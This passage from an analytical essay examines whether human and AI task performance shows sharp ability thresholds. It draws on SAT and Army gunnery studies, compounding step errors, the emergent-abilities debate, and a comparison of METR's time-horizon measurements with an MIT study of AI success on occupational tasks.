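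Self-selection, however, can hide a real floor. Zhou and colleagues note that only 16.5% of students who enter college planning to study medicine finish the courses medical schools require, and that dropout rates are highest in the elementary classes. Their samples included only people who were still majoring in mathematics or physics in their fourth year, or who completed organic chemistry. Students with low SAT scores who stay that long may be unusually determined, or may have scored below their ability on the day of the test. If everyone whose true ability was below the floor had already left, the remaining low scorers would be people whose scores understated their ability, and their good grades would make it look as if there were no floor.

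Bad test days probably don't account for all the exceptions. At Oregon, Hsu and Schombert found that students who retook the SAT gained only 20 to 30 points per section on average. An error of that size could easily explain a physics major with a score of 580, but it is less likely to explain the 14 organic chemistry students who scored below 400 and got more than a B.

### Soldiers on set tasks

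Armies can avoid some of these problems, because they can give every trainee the same task and don't let them quit when it gets hard. In a US Army experiment, 547 trainee tank gunners took a one-hour test in a realistic simulator. A computer acted as the tank commander, finding each target and giving the order to fire, so the scores depended only on the gunner. *Assessing the Impact of Mental Category on Simulated Tank Gunnery Performance* (Graham, 1989) compared the results of soldiers in four aptitude bands.

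| Approximate aptitude percentile | Trainees | Targets hit | Seconds to first shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–100 | 220 | 67.1% | 17.7 |
| 50–64 | 126 | 64.1% | 18.3 |
| 31–49 | 130 | 59.1% | 18.9 |
| 10–30 | 71 | 53.3% | 19.7 |

The lowest aptitude band still hit more than half its targets. No floor appeared in the harder exercises either. The average hit rate ranged from 43% to 81% across the four exercises, but the correlation between aptitude and hits stayed between .22 and .27.

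Even without a minimum ability, these moderate differences could matter a good deal in battle, because a gunner who misses has to spend time on another shot. Graham estimated the time to hit a target as five seconds to find it plus the firing time for each shot. Gunners in the top band need about 1.5 shots per hit at 12.7 seconds each, or 24 seconds in all. Those in the bottom band need about 1.9 shots at 14.7 seconds each, or 33 seconds in all. The top band would therefore make 2.5 hits a minute and the bottom band 1.8, or 27% fewer.

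Results from live firing are less consistent. Graham describes a study by Scribner and colleagues (1984) of 1,131 tank crews in Germany. They estimated that commanders and gunners in the highest aptitude category did about 20% better than those in the lowest with the new M1 tank, and 75% better with the older M60. They thought the M1's fire control system partly made up for lower ability. If so, better equipment can reduce the ability a task requires. But later Army analyses of live firing in 1985 and 1987 found no correlation with aptitude. By then, crews knew the range and could fire again if they failed to qualify, which would have hidden differences between them.

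The result closest to a floor in Graham's review comes from Black and Mitchell (1986), who tested 123 gunners on tasks that included entering data into a simulated tank computer. Soldiers in the lowest aptitude category made up 20% of the sample but earned less than 4% of the points on each test. Those in the top half of the aptitude scale made up 66% and earned about 90%. Per person, the lowest group earned less than about a seventh as many points as the top half. This gap is much larger than the one in the gunnery results, although its size depends on how the tests awarded points.

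In teamwork, able colleagues can sometimes make up for a weaker member. For *Effect of Aptitude on the Performance of Army Communications Operators*, Winkler, Fernandez and Polich (1992) randomly assigned soldiers to three-person teams, so no team could choose abler members. Teams with higher average aptitude were better at providing battlefield communications, and a team's average score predicted success better than its lowest score did. This is evidence against a minimum that every member must reach. Israeli tank crews were a partial exception. Tziner and Eden (1985), whose work Graham also reviews, found that crews of three low-ability soldiers did worse than the members' separate contributions would predict.

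Experience can also make up for lower ability. *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators* (Orvis, Childress and Polich, 1992) found that moving up one aptitude category improved operators' performance at least as much as an extra year of experience. In simulated battles, operators with higher aptitude scores lost fewer of the assets they were defending and shot down more hostile aircraft. A soldier who at first falls short of the required standard might therefore reach it with enough practice.

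All these studies are decades old, and RAND's *Determinants of Productivity for Military Personnel* warns that most research on this subject is somewhat outdated. Like Project A, the American studies leave out the lowest scorers, because US law bars people below the 10th percentile of aptitude from enlisting. These studies therefore could not detect a floor at the 5th percentile.

### Occupational minimums and cut scores

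Linda Gottfredson argued in *Why g Matters* (1997) that occupations have minimum ability levels, which rise with the complexity of the work. Part of the case for such minimums is how much test scores vary within different occupations. According to *Intelligence matters more than you think for career success*, an article by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, scores usually vary more in low-level occupations than in high-level ones, because some high scorers work in low-level jobs but few low scorers reach high-level ones. The upper-left corner of a scatterplot of ability and occupational level is therefore again nearly empty.

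Low scorers may be missing from complex jobs because they can't do the work, or because nobody lets them try. Engineering firms usually want a degree, and many universities select students partly by test scores, so few engineers would have low scores even if many low scorers could do the work. To establish a minimum, researchers would need to see how low scorers perform in the job. Hauser (1998), in *Mental Ability and the Sources of Occupational Success*, judged much of the standard evidence on ability and occupational standing to be weak, though he agreed that ability plays a significant role.

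Employers often set minimum scores, which can make sense even when there is no ability level below which everyone fails. If training places are scarce, an employer may turn away applicants with a 10% chance of success, knowing that some of them would have succeeded. If the colleges in the organic chemistry study had barred everyone with an SAT mathematics score below 500, they would have excluded 3,183 students, including 325 who got more than a B.

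The US military's experience shows how far a cut score can drift from what a job requires. According to *Use of Standardized Aptitude Tests*, applicants must reach a minimum score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test. CNA's *Characteristics of Active Component Accessions* reports that the services introduced new versions of their aptitude tests in 1976 with a scoring error that inflated applicants' scores until it was corrected in 1980. In 1979, 46% of Army recruits had true scores between the 10th and 30th percentiles. Some of that year's recruits would not have qualified under the corrected scale, although neither their ability nor the work had changed.

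## How can sharp task thresholds add up to smooth job performance?

Suppose a server's job consists of ten tasks, with difficulties of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 on an ability scale from 0 to 100. Each task has a perfectly sharp threshold, so a server with an ability of 30 can do three of the tasks, one with 50 can do five, and one with 70 can do seven. If servers' abilities are spread evenly over the scale, a straight line accounts for 99% of the variation in how many tasks they can do. An employer who only counted completed tasks would see performance rise steadily with ability and would not notice the thresholds.

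With sharp thresholds, workers can do exactly those tasks whose difficulty is no higher than their ability. Therefore:

share of tasks done = F(ability)

F(x), the cumulative distribution of task difficulty, is the share of the job's tasks with a difficulty of x or less. F climbs smoothly if a job has many tasks of widely varying difficulty, and it jumps if many tasks are about equally hard. If eight of the ten tasks had difficulties between 48 and 52, with one easier task and one harder, a server could do one task with an ability of 47 and nine with an ability of 53.

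The job curve therefore depends mainly on how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and hardly at all on how sharp each task's threshold is. Suppose the difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit of ability. If every threshold is a perfect step, going from completing 5% of the tasks to completing 95% takes 3.3 units. It still takes 3.3 units if each task has a response curve with a slope of 10, and about 3.8 if the slope is 3. Supervisors' ratings are far too noisy to detect these differences.

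The nearly straight lines in personnel research are evidence against a threshold for whole jobs, but they don't refute thresholds in single tasks. To find those, researchers would have to compare people of different ability on the same task. Even the tank gunnery scores in Graham's study were averages over many targets, some of which may have been harder to hit.

Averages over tasks hide thresholds in AI systems too, including in the success rates by task length that Mertens and colleagues plotted. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a smooth curve can arise even if a system always completes some tasks and never completes the others. Running each task several times helps to test whether this is happening. Five independent attempts at a task with a 50% chance of success will all end the same way only 6% of the time, whereas attempts at a task the system always or never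 completes will always agree. Zhao cites an analysis of repeated runs collected by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, in which all attempts agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. So the success curves for individual tasks are steep relative to the differences in difficulty between tasks, though they could still be gentle relative to the progress from one AI model to the next.

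### When every step has to succeed

Conversely, smooth gains on individual steps can produce a sharp rise in success on the whole task. Suppose a task has n steps, a worker gets each one right with probability p, and a single error spoils the result. If errors are independent, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% would then raise the success rate on a ten-step task from about 35% to about 90%.

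| Success per step | All of 10 steps right | All of 100 steps right | Steps at which the overall chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | under 0.01% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

The last column uses a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If a system gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p). A rise in p from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it lets the system complete tasks ten times longer with the same probability of success. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests of short tasks can therefore make AI progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

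The rise is less sharp when plotted against ability, because the last few percentage points of success on each step are hard to gain. On a response curve with a slope of 1, raising the success rate on a step from 90% to 99% takes 2.4 units of ability. The chance of getting all ten steps right goes from 5% to 95% over 4.2 units, compared with 5.9 for a single step and 4.1 for 100 steps. Requiring every step to succeed makes the curve somewhat steeper, but mostly it moves the rise to a higher level of ability. For ten steps, the overall chance reaches 50% at 2.6 units above the difficulty of each step.

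### What happens when errors are related or workers recover

The product rule assumes that errors are independent, that p stays the same throughout, and that nobody corrects a mistake. Relaxing these assumptions can greatly change the result.

Errors often come in clusters. Suppose a worker gets every step right on half of all days, and has an 80% chance of getting each step right on the other days. The average is 90% per step, but the chance of getting ten steps right is 55%, compared with 35% if errors were independent. If all ten steps always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 90%, and the curve for the whole task would be no sharper than the curve for one step. Errors can also be spread out. If exactly one step in ten failed every time, the worker would still get 90% of steps right but would never complete the task.

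*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the product rule on 19 AI models that had to repair and run software workflows. Each workflow linked up to 20 subtasks, which the models also attempted one at a time. For the 20-subtask workflows, excluding two that no model completed, the product rule predicts a 41% success rate, but the models succeeded 74% of the time. In 77% of the failures, the model did all the required work in the software but gave a wrong or incomplete final answer.

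Wan and colleagues give two likely reasons for the gap. A model that handles the early part of a workflow tends to handle the later part too, so its errors are not independent. The grader also didn't check every intermediate step, so a model could pass without getting all 20 subtasks right. The experiment doesn't show how much each reason contributed, so it is better evidence against forecasting with the product rule than for any particular correction to it.

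The success rate per step can also fall as a task gets longer. In four experiments with two models, Zhao doubled the number of steps requested, and accuracy on the same opening steps fell each time. Longer lists in the instructions seem to have been the largest cause. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers from a list. Accuracy declined in later turns even when the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with correct ones. If the success rate fell evenly from 99% to 90% over ten steps, the chance of completing all ten would be 57%, compared with 90% if the rate stayed at 99%.

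A constant chance of failure is still a useful starting point. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord assumed that an AI system is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. The tasks it completes 80% of the time would then be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. According to Zhao, Ord concluded in 2026 that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. But a mixture of tasks can produce this decline even if the risk is constant within each task. The system fails the riskier tasks early, so the tasks it is still working on after an hour are mostly safer ones.

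Recovery from errors matters even more. If a worker notices every error and can retry once, with the same 90% chance of success, success per step rises to 99% and success over ten steps rises from 35% to 90%. If the worker notices only half the errors, success over ten steps is 57%. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) seldom recover from their first mistake and rarely detect it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run ended, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Because they studied only failures, their sample leaves out runs in which an agent corrected itself.

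Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in a model's record of its earlier answers, it made more errors afterwards. Models that reason at length before answering didn't have this problem. The additional errors do no extra harm if a single error already spoils the task, but they make recovery harder.

### A pass mark for a whole job

*A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (Celis, Huang and Vishnoi, 2025) derives a sharp threshold for whole jobs without requiring every step to succeed. In its model, a job consists of tasks that each draw on several skills. Each skill has a decision part, such as working out why a program crashes, and an action part, such as writing the corrected code. Each of these subskills has a difficulty between 0 and 1. The performance of a worker, human or AI, on a subskill is their average at that difficulty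 plus random noise.

The error rate on a subskill is 1 minus the worker's performance on it. One function combines the two subskill errors into a skill error, another combines skill errors into a task error, and a third combines task errors into an error rate for the job. In the simplest version, all three functions are averages. The worker succeeds if the job's error rate is no higher than a chosen limit, τ.

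The threshold arises because a worker's error rate is averaged across skills and then compared with a pass mark, τ. Suppose τ is 25%, and random noise typically moves a worker's overall error rate by one percentage point. A worker with an expected error rate of 26% passes about 16% of the time, and a worker with 24% passes about 84% of the time. In a job with more skills, the noise in different skills cancels out more, so workers go from failing to passing over a narrower range of ability. If the noise is independent across skills, the width of that range is proportional to the noise in each skill divided by the square root of the number of skills.

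In one simulated job with 20 skills, Celis and colleagues raised decision ability by 4.3%, from 0.492 to 0.513, and the chance of success rose from 20% to 80%. Their formula implies that the expected error rate fell by only about half a percentage point. A supervisor who rated these workers on average quality would hardly notice a difference, while one who recorded only whether they met the standard would see a large jump.

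Judging a job by its average score against a pass mark can produce a much sharper threshold than requiring every step to succeed. Suppose a job has 100 equally hard steps, each with a slope of 1. If a worker needs to get at least half of them right, the chance of passing rises from 5% to 95% over about 0.7 units of ability, compared with 4.1 units if every step must be right. Celis and colleagues likewise find that the width of this range depends heavily on how errors combine, and that under some rules it doesn't shrink as jobs get larger.

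Their example based on real job descriptions has a much gentler threshold. They took 18 skills and 17 tasks for computer programmers from O\*NET, along with ratings of the level of each skill the job requires. They asked the language model GPT-4o how much each skill involves decisions and which tasks use it. They estimated abilities from an AI benchmark that people had also taken, and set τ at 45%. Decision ability then had to rise by 0.27, more than a quarter of the whole scale, to raise the chance of success from 20% to 80%. When they made errors partly depend on a shared condition such as fatigue, the required increase was 0.44.

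The calculation shows that such a threshold is possible, but not that programming jobs have one. Celis and colleagues chose the pass mark themselves and didn't compare the results with real programmers' performance. Whether real jobs have a pass mark is an empirical question. A company may dismiss a programmer whose work falls below a fixed standard, or it may pay less for slightly worse work.

### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

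AI researchers have argued about the same problem since 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the well-known example of three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

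Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed many of these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. An addition gets full marks only if every digit is right, so the product rule applies. If the answers had three digits and errors were independent, the three accuracy figures would correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% success per digit. Per-digit accuracy would then have risen by about 19 percentage points for each doubling of model size between the first two models and about 13 points per doubling after that, even though gains in whole-answer accuracy sped up.

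More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the whole answer to match exactly. The other awards a point on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the right one from 49% to 51% changes the score from 0 to 1. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for the same answers, performance improved smoothly. They also tested smaller models on more arithmetic problems and found that their accuracy, which had looked like zero, was above chance. They acknowledged that errors are not independent, and didn't claim that language models can never have emergent abilities.

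But users often need the whole answer to be right. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei replied that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use. Partial credit can also favour answers that are far off. Berti and colleagues point out that if the right sum is 9724, 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the problem to that of an athlete whose jumps get higher gradually but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises suddenly.

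Wei's reply matters more for automation, because a restaurant can't give a guest a bill that is only mostly right. Gradual improvement on parts of a task would still be useful if it let people forecast when a model will get the whole task right, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it did. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring might make gradual improvement look like emergence, but performance on some tasks, such as converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, rose sharply even with partial credit.

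*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Berti and colleagues review newer evidence on both sides. Du and colleagues (2024) still found jumps on two broad knowledge tests when they used continuous scoring. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a model's training text and found that the model memorized almost none of them until the biographies' share of the text passed a critical level. By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks across two sets of models, one with 1,186 and the other with 4,569. But benchmark scores are averages, which can hide sharp thresholds on single questions.

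Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation for both jumps and smooth curves. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in size and random starting conditions, then tested whether the models could add longer numbers than those in their training examples. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that had largely failed, and the groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error. Once models were large enough to learn the skill at all, the share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A developer who trains one model at each size may therefore see a sudden jump, while the average over many training runs improves smoothly.

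## Does AI success change sharply or gradually across tasks and over time?

Two research groups have measured how AI success falls as tasks get longer. METR found a steep drop on software tasks, while Mertens and colleagues, most of them at MIT's FutureTech group, found an almost flat curve on written tasks from nearly the whole range of US occupations. A steeper curve suggests that AI will master a task more suddenly, but this also depends on how fast the curve moves as new models come out and how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

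### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

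Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and Kwa and colleagues averaged the times of those who succeeded. They estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. For each model they fitted this curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. This is the response curve from item response theory, with log h as ability and log t as difficulty. Unusually, the difficulty comes from timing people rather than from the test results.

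A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. The people METR timed were new to each project, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do whatever a professional does in two hours. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real METR coding jobs, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025, doubling about every seven months. To see what had improved, Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts. In 12 of 31 failures, a version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failures, though it gave up too early in half of the 32.

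### From two hours to a working week

Horizons have since grown so long that METR has had trouble measuring them. It estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

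METR then built longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The same article gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

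Estimates of a single model's time horizon are very uncertain. In January 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours. The estimates depend most on the choice of tasks. When METR excluded the tasks it had made public, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Expanding the task set lowered METR's (2026) estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

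The growth rate is much more certain than the horizons themselves, because an error that affects all models equally leaves it unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, treating human completion times as uncertain, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could still shift the horizons 2.3-fold in either direction.

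Even if AI time horizons double at a steady rate, some doublings require larger improvements in ability than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each of 228 METR tasks was for 26 AI systems and compared this with the time people needed. Difficulty rose with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that could do three-minute tasks could therefore do most 30-minute ones after a small improvement, while going from 30 minutes to five hours took a much larger one. Some of the growth in horizons during the GPT-4 era came from models moving through this 2-to-30-minute range.

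Researchers also disagree about the long-run trend. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it saw no sign of a slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling. Jonas Moss argued in February 2026 that METR's data can't distinguish between possible trajectories. According to METR, changing the assumption about how much easier each doubling becomes can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050 in one model of AI timelines.

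### The MIT study

Mertens and colleagues asked whether success also falls steeply with task length in ordinary work. They used GPT-4 to select the O\*NET task statements where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, and 63% of the statements qualified. GPT-5 then wrote realistic scenarios of about 150 words each, such as the restaurant checks. The July 2026 version of the MIT study covers 12,078 scenarios based on 6,648 tasks.

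The researchers asked 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 for answers of no more than 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation estimated how long each task would take and rated five models' answers, without being told that AI had written them. They judged the answer usable without edits in 60% of 60,845 ratings, at least as good as an average worker's in about 50%, and better in 27%.

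Success fell only slightly with length. The slope was −0.27 per tenfold increase in length. The results differed between job families, O\*NET's broad groups of occupations:

| Job family | Usable without edits | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | −0.39 | 0.11 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | −0.34 | 0.08 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | −0.29 | 0.06 |
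| Management | 56.0% | −0.28 | 0.06 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | −0.14 | 0.07 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | −0.06 | 0.07 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 0.07 | 0.20 |

In about half of the 22 families, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Length could still matter in these families, because several of them had few ratings. Legal work, for example, had only 600, and its slope could plausibly be as steep as −0.3. But no family's results are compatible with a slope of −1 or steeper.

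Newer models did better than older ones on both short and long tasks. By the paper's equation, models from 2025 gave usable answers to 72% of six-minute tasks, compared with 64% for older models. On 40-hour tasks, the figures were 56% and 47%. The advantage of larger models over smaller ones shrank with task length, from about 10 percentage points on six-minute tasks to about 6 on 40-hour tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine shorter pieces of work.

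METR found something similar in its own data. A single slope shared by all models predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a separate slope for each model did. In both data sets, then, progress mostly moves the curve toward longer tasks without making it steeper or flatter.

### Projecting the curve to 2030

The leading models' log-odds of success rose by 0.41 per year. These models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take 1.5 hours in the second quarter of 2024, and on more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project that if this pace continues, success rates will reach 88–97% on most tasks by 2030. For the median task, which started at 56.6%, five and a half more years would add about 2.3 to the log-odds and raise the success rate to roughly 93%.

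The projection extends a 15-month trend over more than five years, and Mertens and colleagues call it an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. But every model in the study predates the current generation. If the trend has held, success on 1.5-hour tasks should now be near 80%. The figure could be higher, because METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before, though gains on software may not carry over to other work.

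METR's exponential and the S-shaped path in this projection can describe the same progress. They do so if the log-odds of success rise by a fixed amount each year and fall by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in task length. The length of task that a model completes half the time then grows exponentially, while the success rate on tasks of any one length follows the S-shaped curve.

### How different are the slopes?

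Mertens and colleagues applied their equation to METR's 2025 data and got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the slope in their own data. The slope is even steeper for single models. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those it completes 50% of the time. Going from 50% to 80% success raises the log-odds by 1.39, and a fivefold difference in length is 0.70 on a base-10 log scale, so the slope is about −1.39/0.70, or −2.0.

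Pooling probably explains most of the difference between −1.08 and −2.0. A single curve drawn through the results of both GPT-2 and o3 has to span seconds to hours, so it is flatter than either model's own curve. The models in the MIT study were much closer in ability, and their separate curves were mostly no steeper than the pooled one.

An even steeper curve follows from the constant risk of failure per minute, or "constant hazard", assumed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* With h as the time horizon, success on a task of length t is:

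p = 0.5^(t/h)

This table applies each curve to a system that completes 60% of tasks of some length:

| Curve | Slope per tenfold increase in length | Success on tasks ten times longer |
|---|---|---|
| MIT study | −0.27 | 53% |
| METR's data, as Mertens and colleagues re-estimated them | −1.08 | 34% |
| METR's data, single models | about −2.0 | 17% |
| Constant hazard | varies | 0.6% |

A constant-hazard model, which assumes the risk of failure stays the same throughout a task, makes success fall too steeply with task length to match either data set. It implies that the 50% horizon is about three times the 80% horizon, a smaller gap than METR found, and it fits the MIT data very poorly. METR also tried a Weibull curve, which lets the risk of failure change during a task. This curve predicted held-out results about as well as the usual one.

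METR's slopes are sensitive to a few odd failures. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person a few minutes or less, which flattened its fitted curve. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Those figures imply the slope steepened from about −1.4 to about −2.2. So a model can have a fairly sharp limit on long tasks even when a few errors on trivial ones make its curve look gradual.

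### Why doubling times mislead

The MIT study's doubling time is 2.7 months, far shorter than the seven months that Kwa and colleagues reported. It would be natural to conclude that AI is improving faster at ordinary work than at software. But the doubling time depends on the slope as well as on how much the models improve:

months to double = 12 × 0.301 × slope / yearly gain in log-odds

The slope is given here without its minus sign, and 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. For the leading models in the MIT study, the slope was 0.308 and the yearly gain was 0.411, which gives a doubling time of 2.7 months. With a slope of 1.08 and the same yearly gain, the doubling time would be 9.5 months. The doubling time is shorter when the curve is flatter because a small improvement in success is then enough to reach much longer tasks.

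Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates. On their tasks, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. When success requires an answer better than an average worker's, the failure rate takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve, yet the doubling time for task length is only 1.6 months.

Log-odds allow a fairer comparison. With a slope of 2.0, a doubling every seven months means a gain of about 1.0 in log-odds per year, and a doubling every 3.6 months means a gain of about 2.0. AI has therefore been improving two to five times as fast at METR's software tasks as at the tasks in the MIT study, although the doubling times suggest the opposite.

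At the same rates, AI would take years to go from frequent failure to frequent success, at least for the average task of a given length. Raising success from 10% to 90% requires a gain of 4.4 in log-odds, which would take almost 11 years at the MIT study's pace. On METR's tasks, the horizon would have to grow about 160-fold, which would take a little over four years at the slower doubling time and just over two at the faster one. Both changes are much slower than going from getting split checks wrong in spring to getting practically all of them right by autumn.

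### Why did the two studies get different slopes?

Workers in the MIT study estimated how long each task would take, and random errors in their estimates flatten the slope. Mertens and colleagues tested this effect by adding random errors to the reported times. Flattening the slope from −1.08 to −0.27 required a typical error of 5.5-fold, which they considered implausibly large.

The test is less reassuring than it looks because it treats the reported times as correct and then adds error to them. If the reported times already contain error, part of their spread comes from that error, and by a rough calculation a typical error of about 2.4-fold would be enough. METR says 80% of its researchers' estimates of task length are within fourfold of the true value, which implies a typical error nearly that large, about twofold.

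Still, errors in the times are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the typical error were 2.4-fold, four in five of the tasks would really take between about one and seven hours, although workers reported times from half an hour to 25 hours. That range seems too narrow for tasks as different as restaurant checks and project presentations. With a typical error of twofold, the true slope would be about −0.5, well short of −1.08. Careless respondents don't seem to be the cause either, since the slope was the same for people who passed every attention check and people who failed one.

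**Lenient or inconsistent raters.** Raters may have accepted poor answers. If the only problem was that their standard was too low, a stricter one should give a steeper slope, but the slope was shallower for superior answers (−0.21) than for answers of at least average quality (−0.26).

Raters could also have missed more errors in long tasks, which are harder to check, and a stricter standard wouldn't reveal that. To make a true fall from 60% to 17% look like a fall from 60% to 53%, they would have had to accept more than four in ten of the bad answers to long tasks while catching every bad answer to short ones. That is a large difference, but a smaller one is plausible. Mertens and colleagues argue that noise in the ratings is unlikely to bias their results much, but random misjudgments also flatten the slope. If raters misjudged one in five answers, good and bad alike, the measured gap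 between short and long tasks would be 40% smaller than the real one.

METR's data include some tasks that take only seconds, where success is nearly certain, while the MIT study has almost none. This difference has little effect on the slope, which changed only from −1.08 to −0.99 when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data.

METR tests software and research tasks, while the MIT study covers work ranging from management to food service. Subject matter alone can't explain the gap, though, because computer and mathematical occupations had a slope of just −0.29 in the MIT study.

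**The form of the task.** A METR task may require a model to run programs, read the results and fix errors over many steps. A task in the MIT study requires one written answer and includes all the information needed to produce it. GPT-5 also filtered out scenarios that a language model couldn't complete from text alone, which probably removed many of the long tasks that depend on files, software or colleagues.

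Mertens and colleagues note that the 700-word limit may have made the slope steeper by hurting models on long tasks, but they doubt that it mattered much because 84% of answers were under 600 words. The limit may also have made the slope flatter by turning large jobs into small ones. For example, a worker who says that a status presentation takes four hours may be counting the time to collect the figures, which the model already had.

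A derivation by Mertens and colleagues shows why form could matter so much. They assume that a task of length T has a number of critical steps proportional to T^γ, and that one serious error at any of them ruins the result. How far a model gets before such an error varies between attempts, with a spread of σ on a logarithmic scale. The slope is then −γ/σ. If a task ten times longer has ten times as many critical steps, γ is 1, and METR's slope of −2.0 implies σ is 0.5. With the same σ, the MIT slope implies γ is about 0.14, so a task ten times longer has only about 36% more critical steps.

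That is plausible for written answers. A long summary takes more reading and writing than a short one, but it may have few extra places where a single mistake makes it useless. The form of the tasks is therefore the most convincing explanation of the gap, though errors in times and ratings probably add to it. If so, the flat slope applies to work that someone can hand over as a self-contained question, and the slope may be much steeper in the same occupation for work with many dependent steps.

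### Sudden changes behind a smooth average

The slope measures how well the time a task takes people predicts AI success. Even a flat slope doesn't show that success on each task changes gradually, because averages can hide sharp thresholds.

The time a task takes humans does not always predict AI success well. Nguyen and Fithian report that when METR extended its method to questions about videos, human time correlated only weakly with success. METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance software jobs and a model's success on them, although price should roughly reflect the hours of work.

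When METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A "50% success rate" at that length is therefore mostly an average of tasks the model always completes and tasks it always fails.

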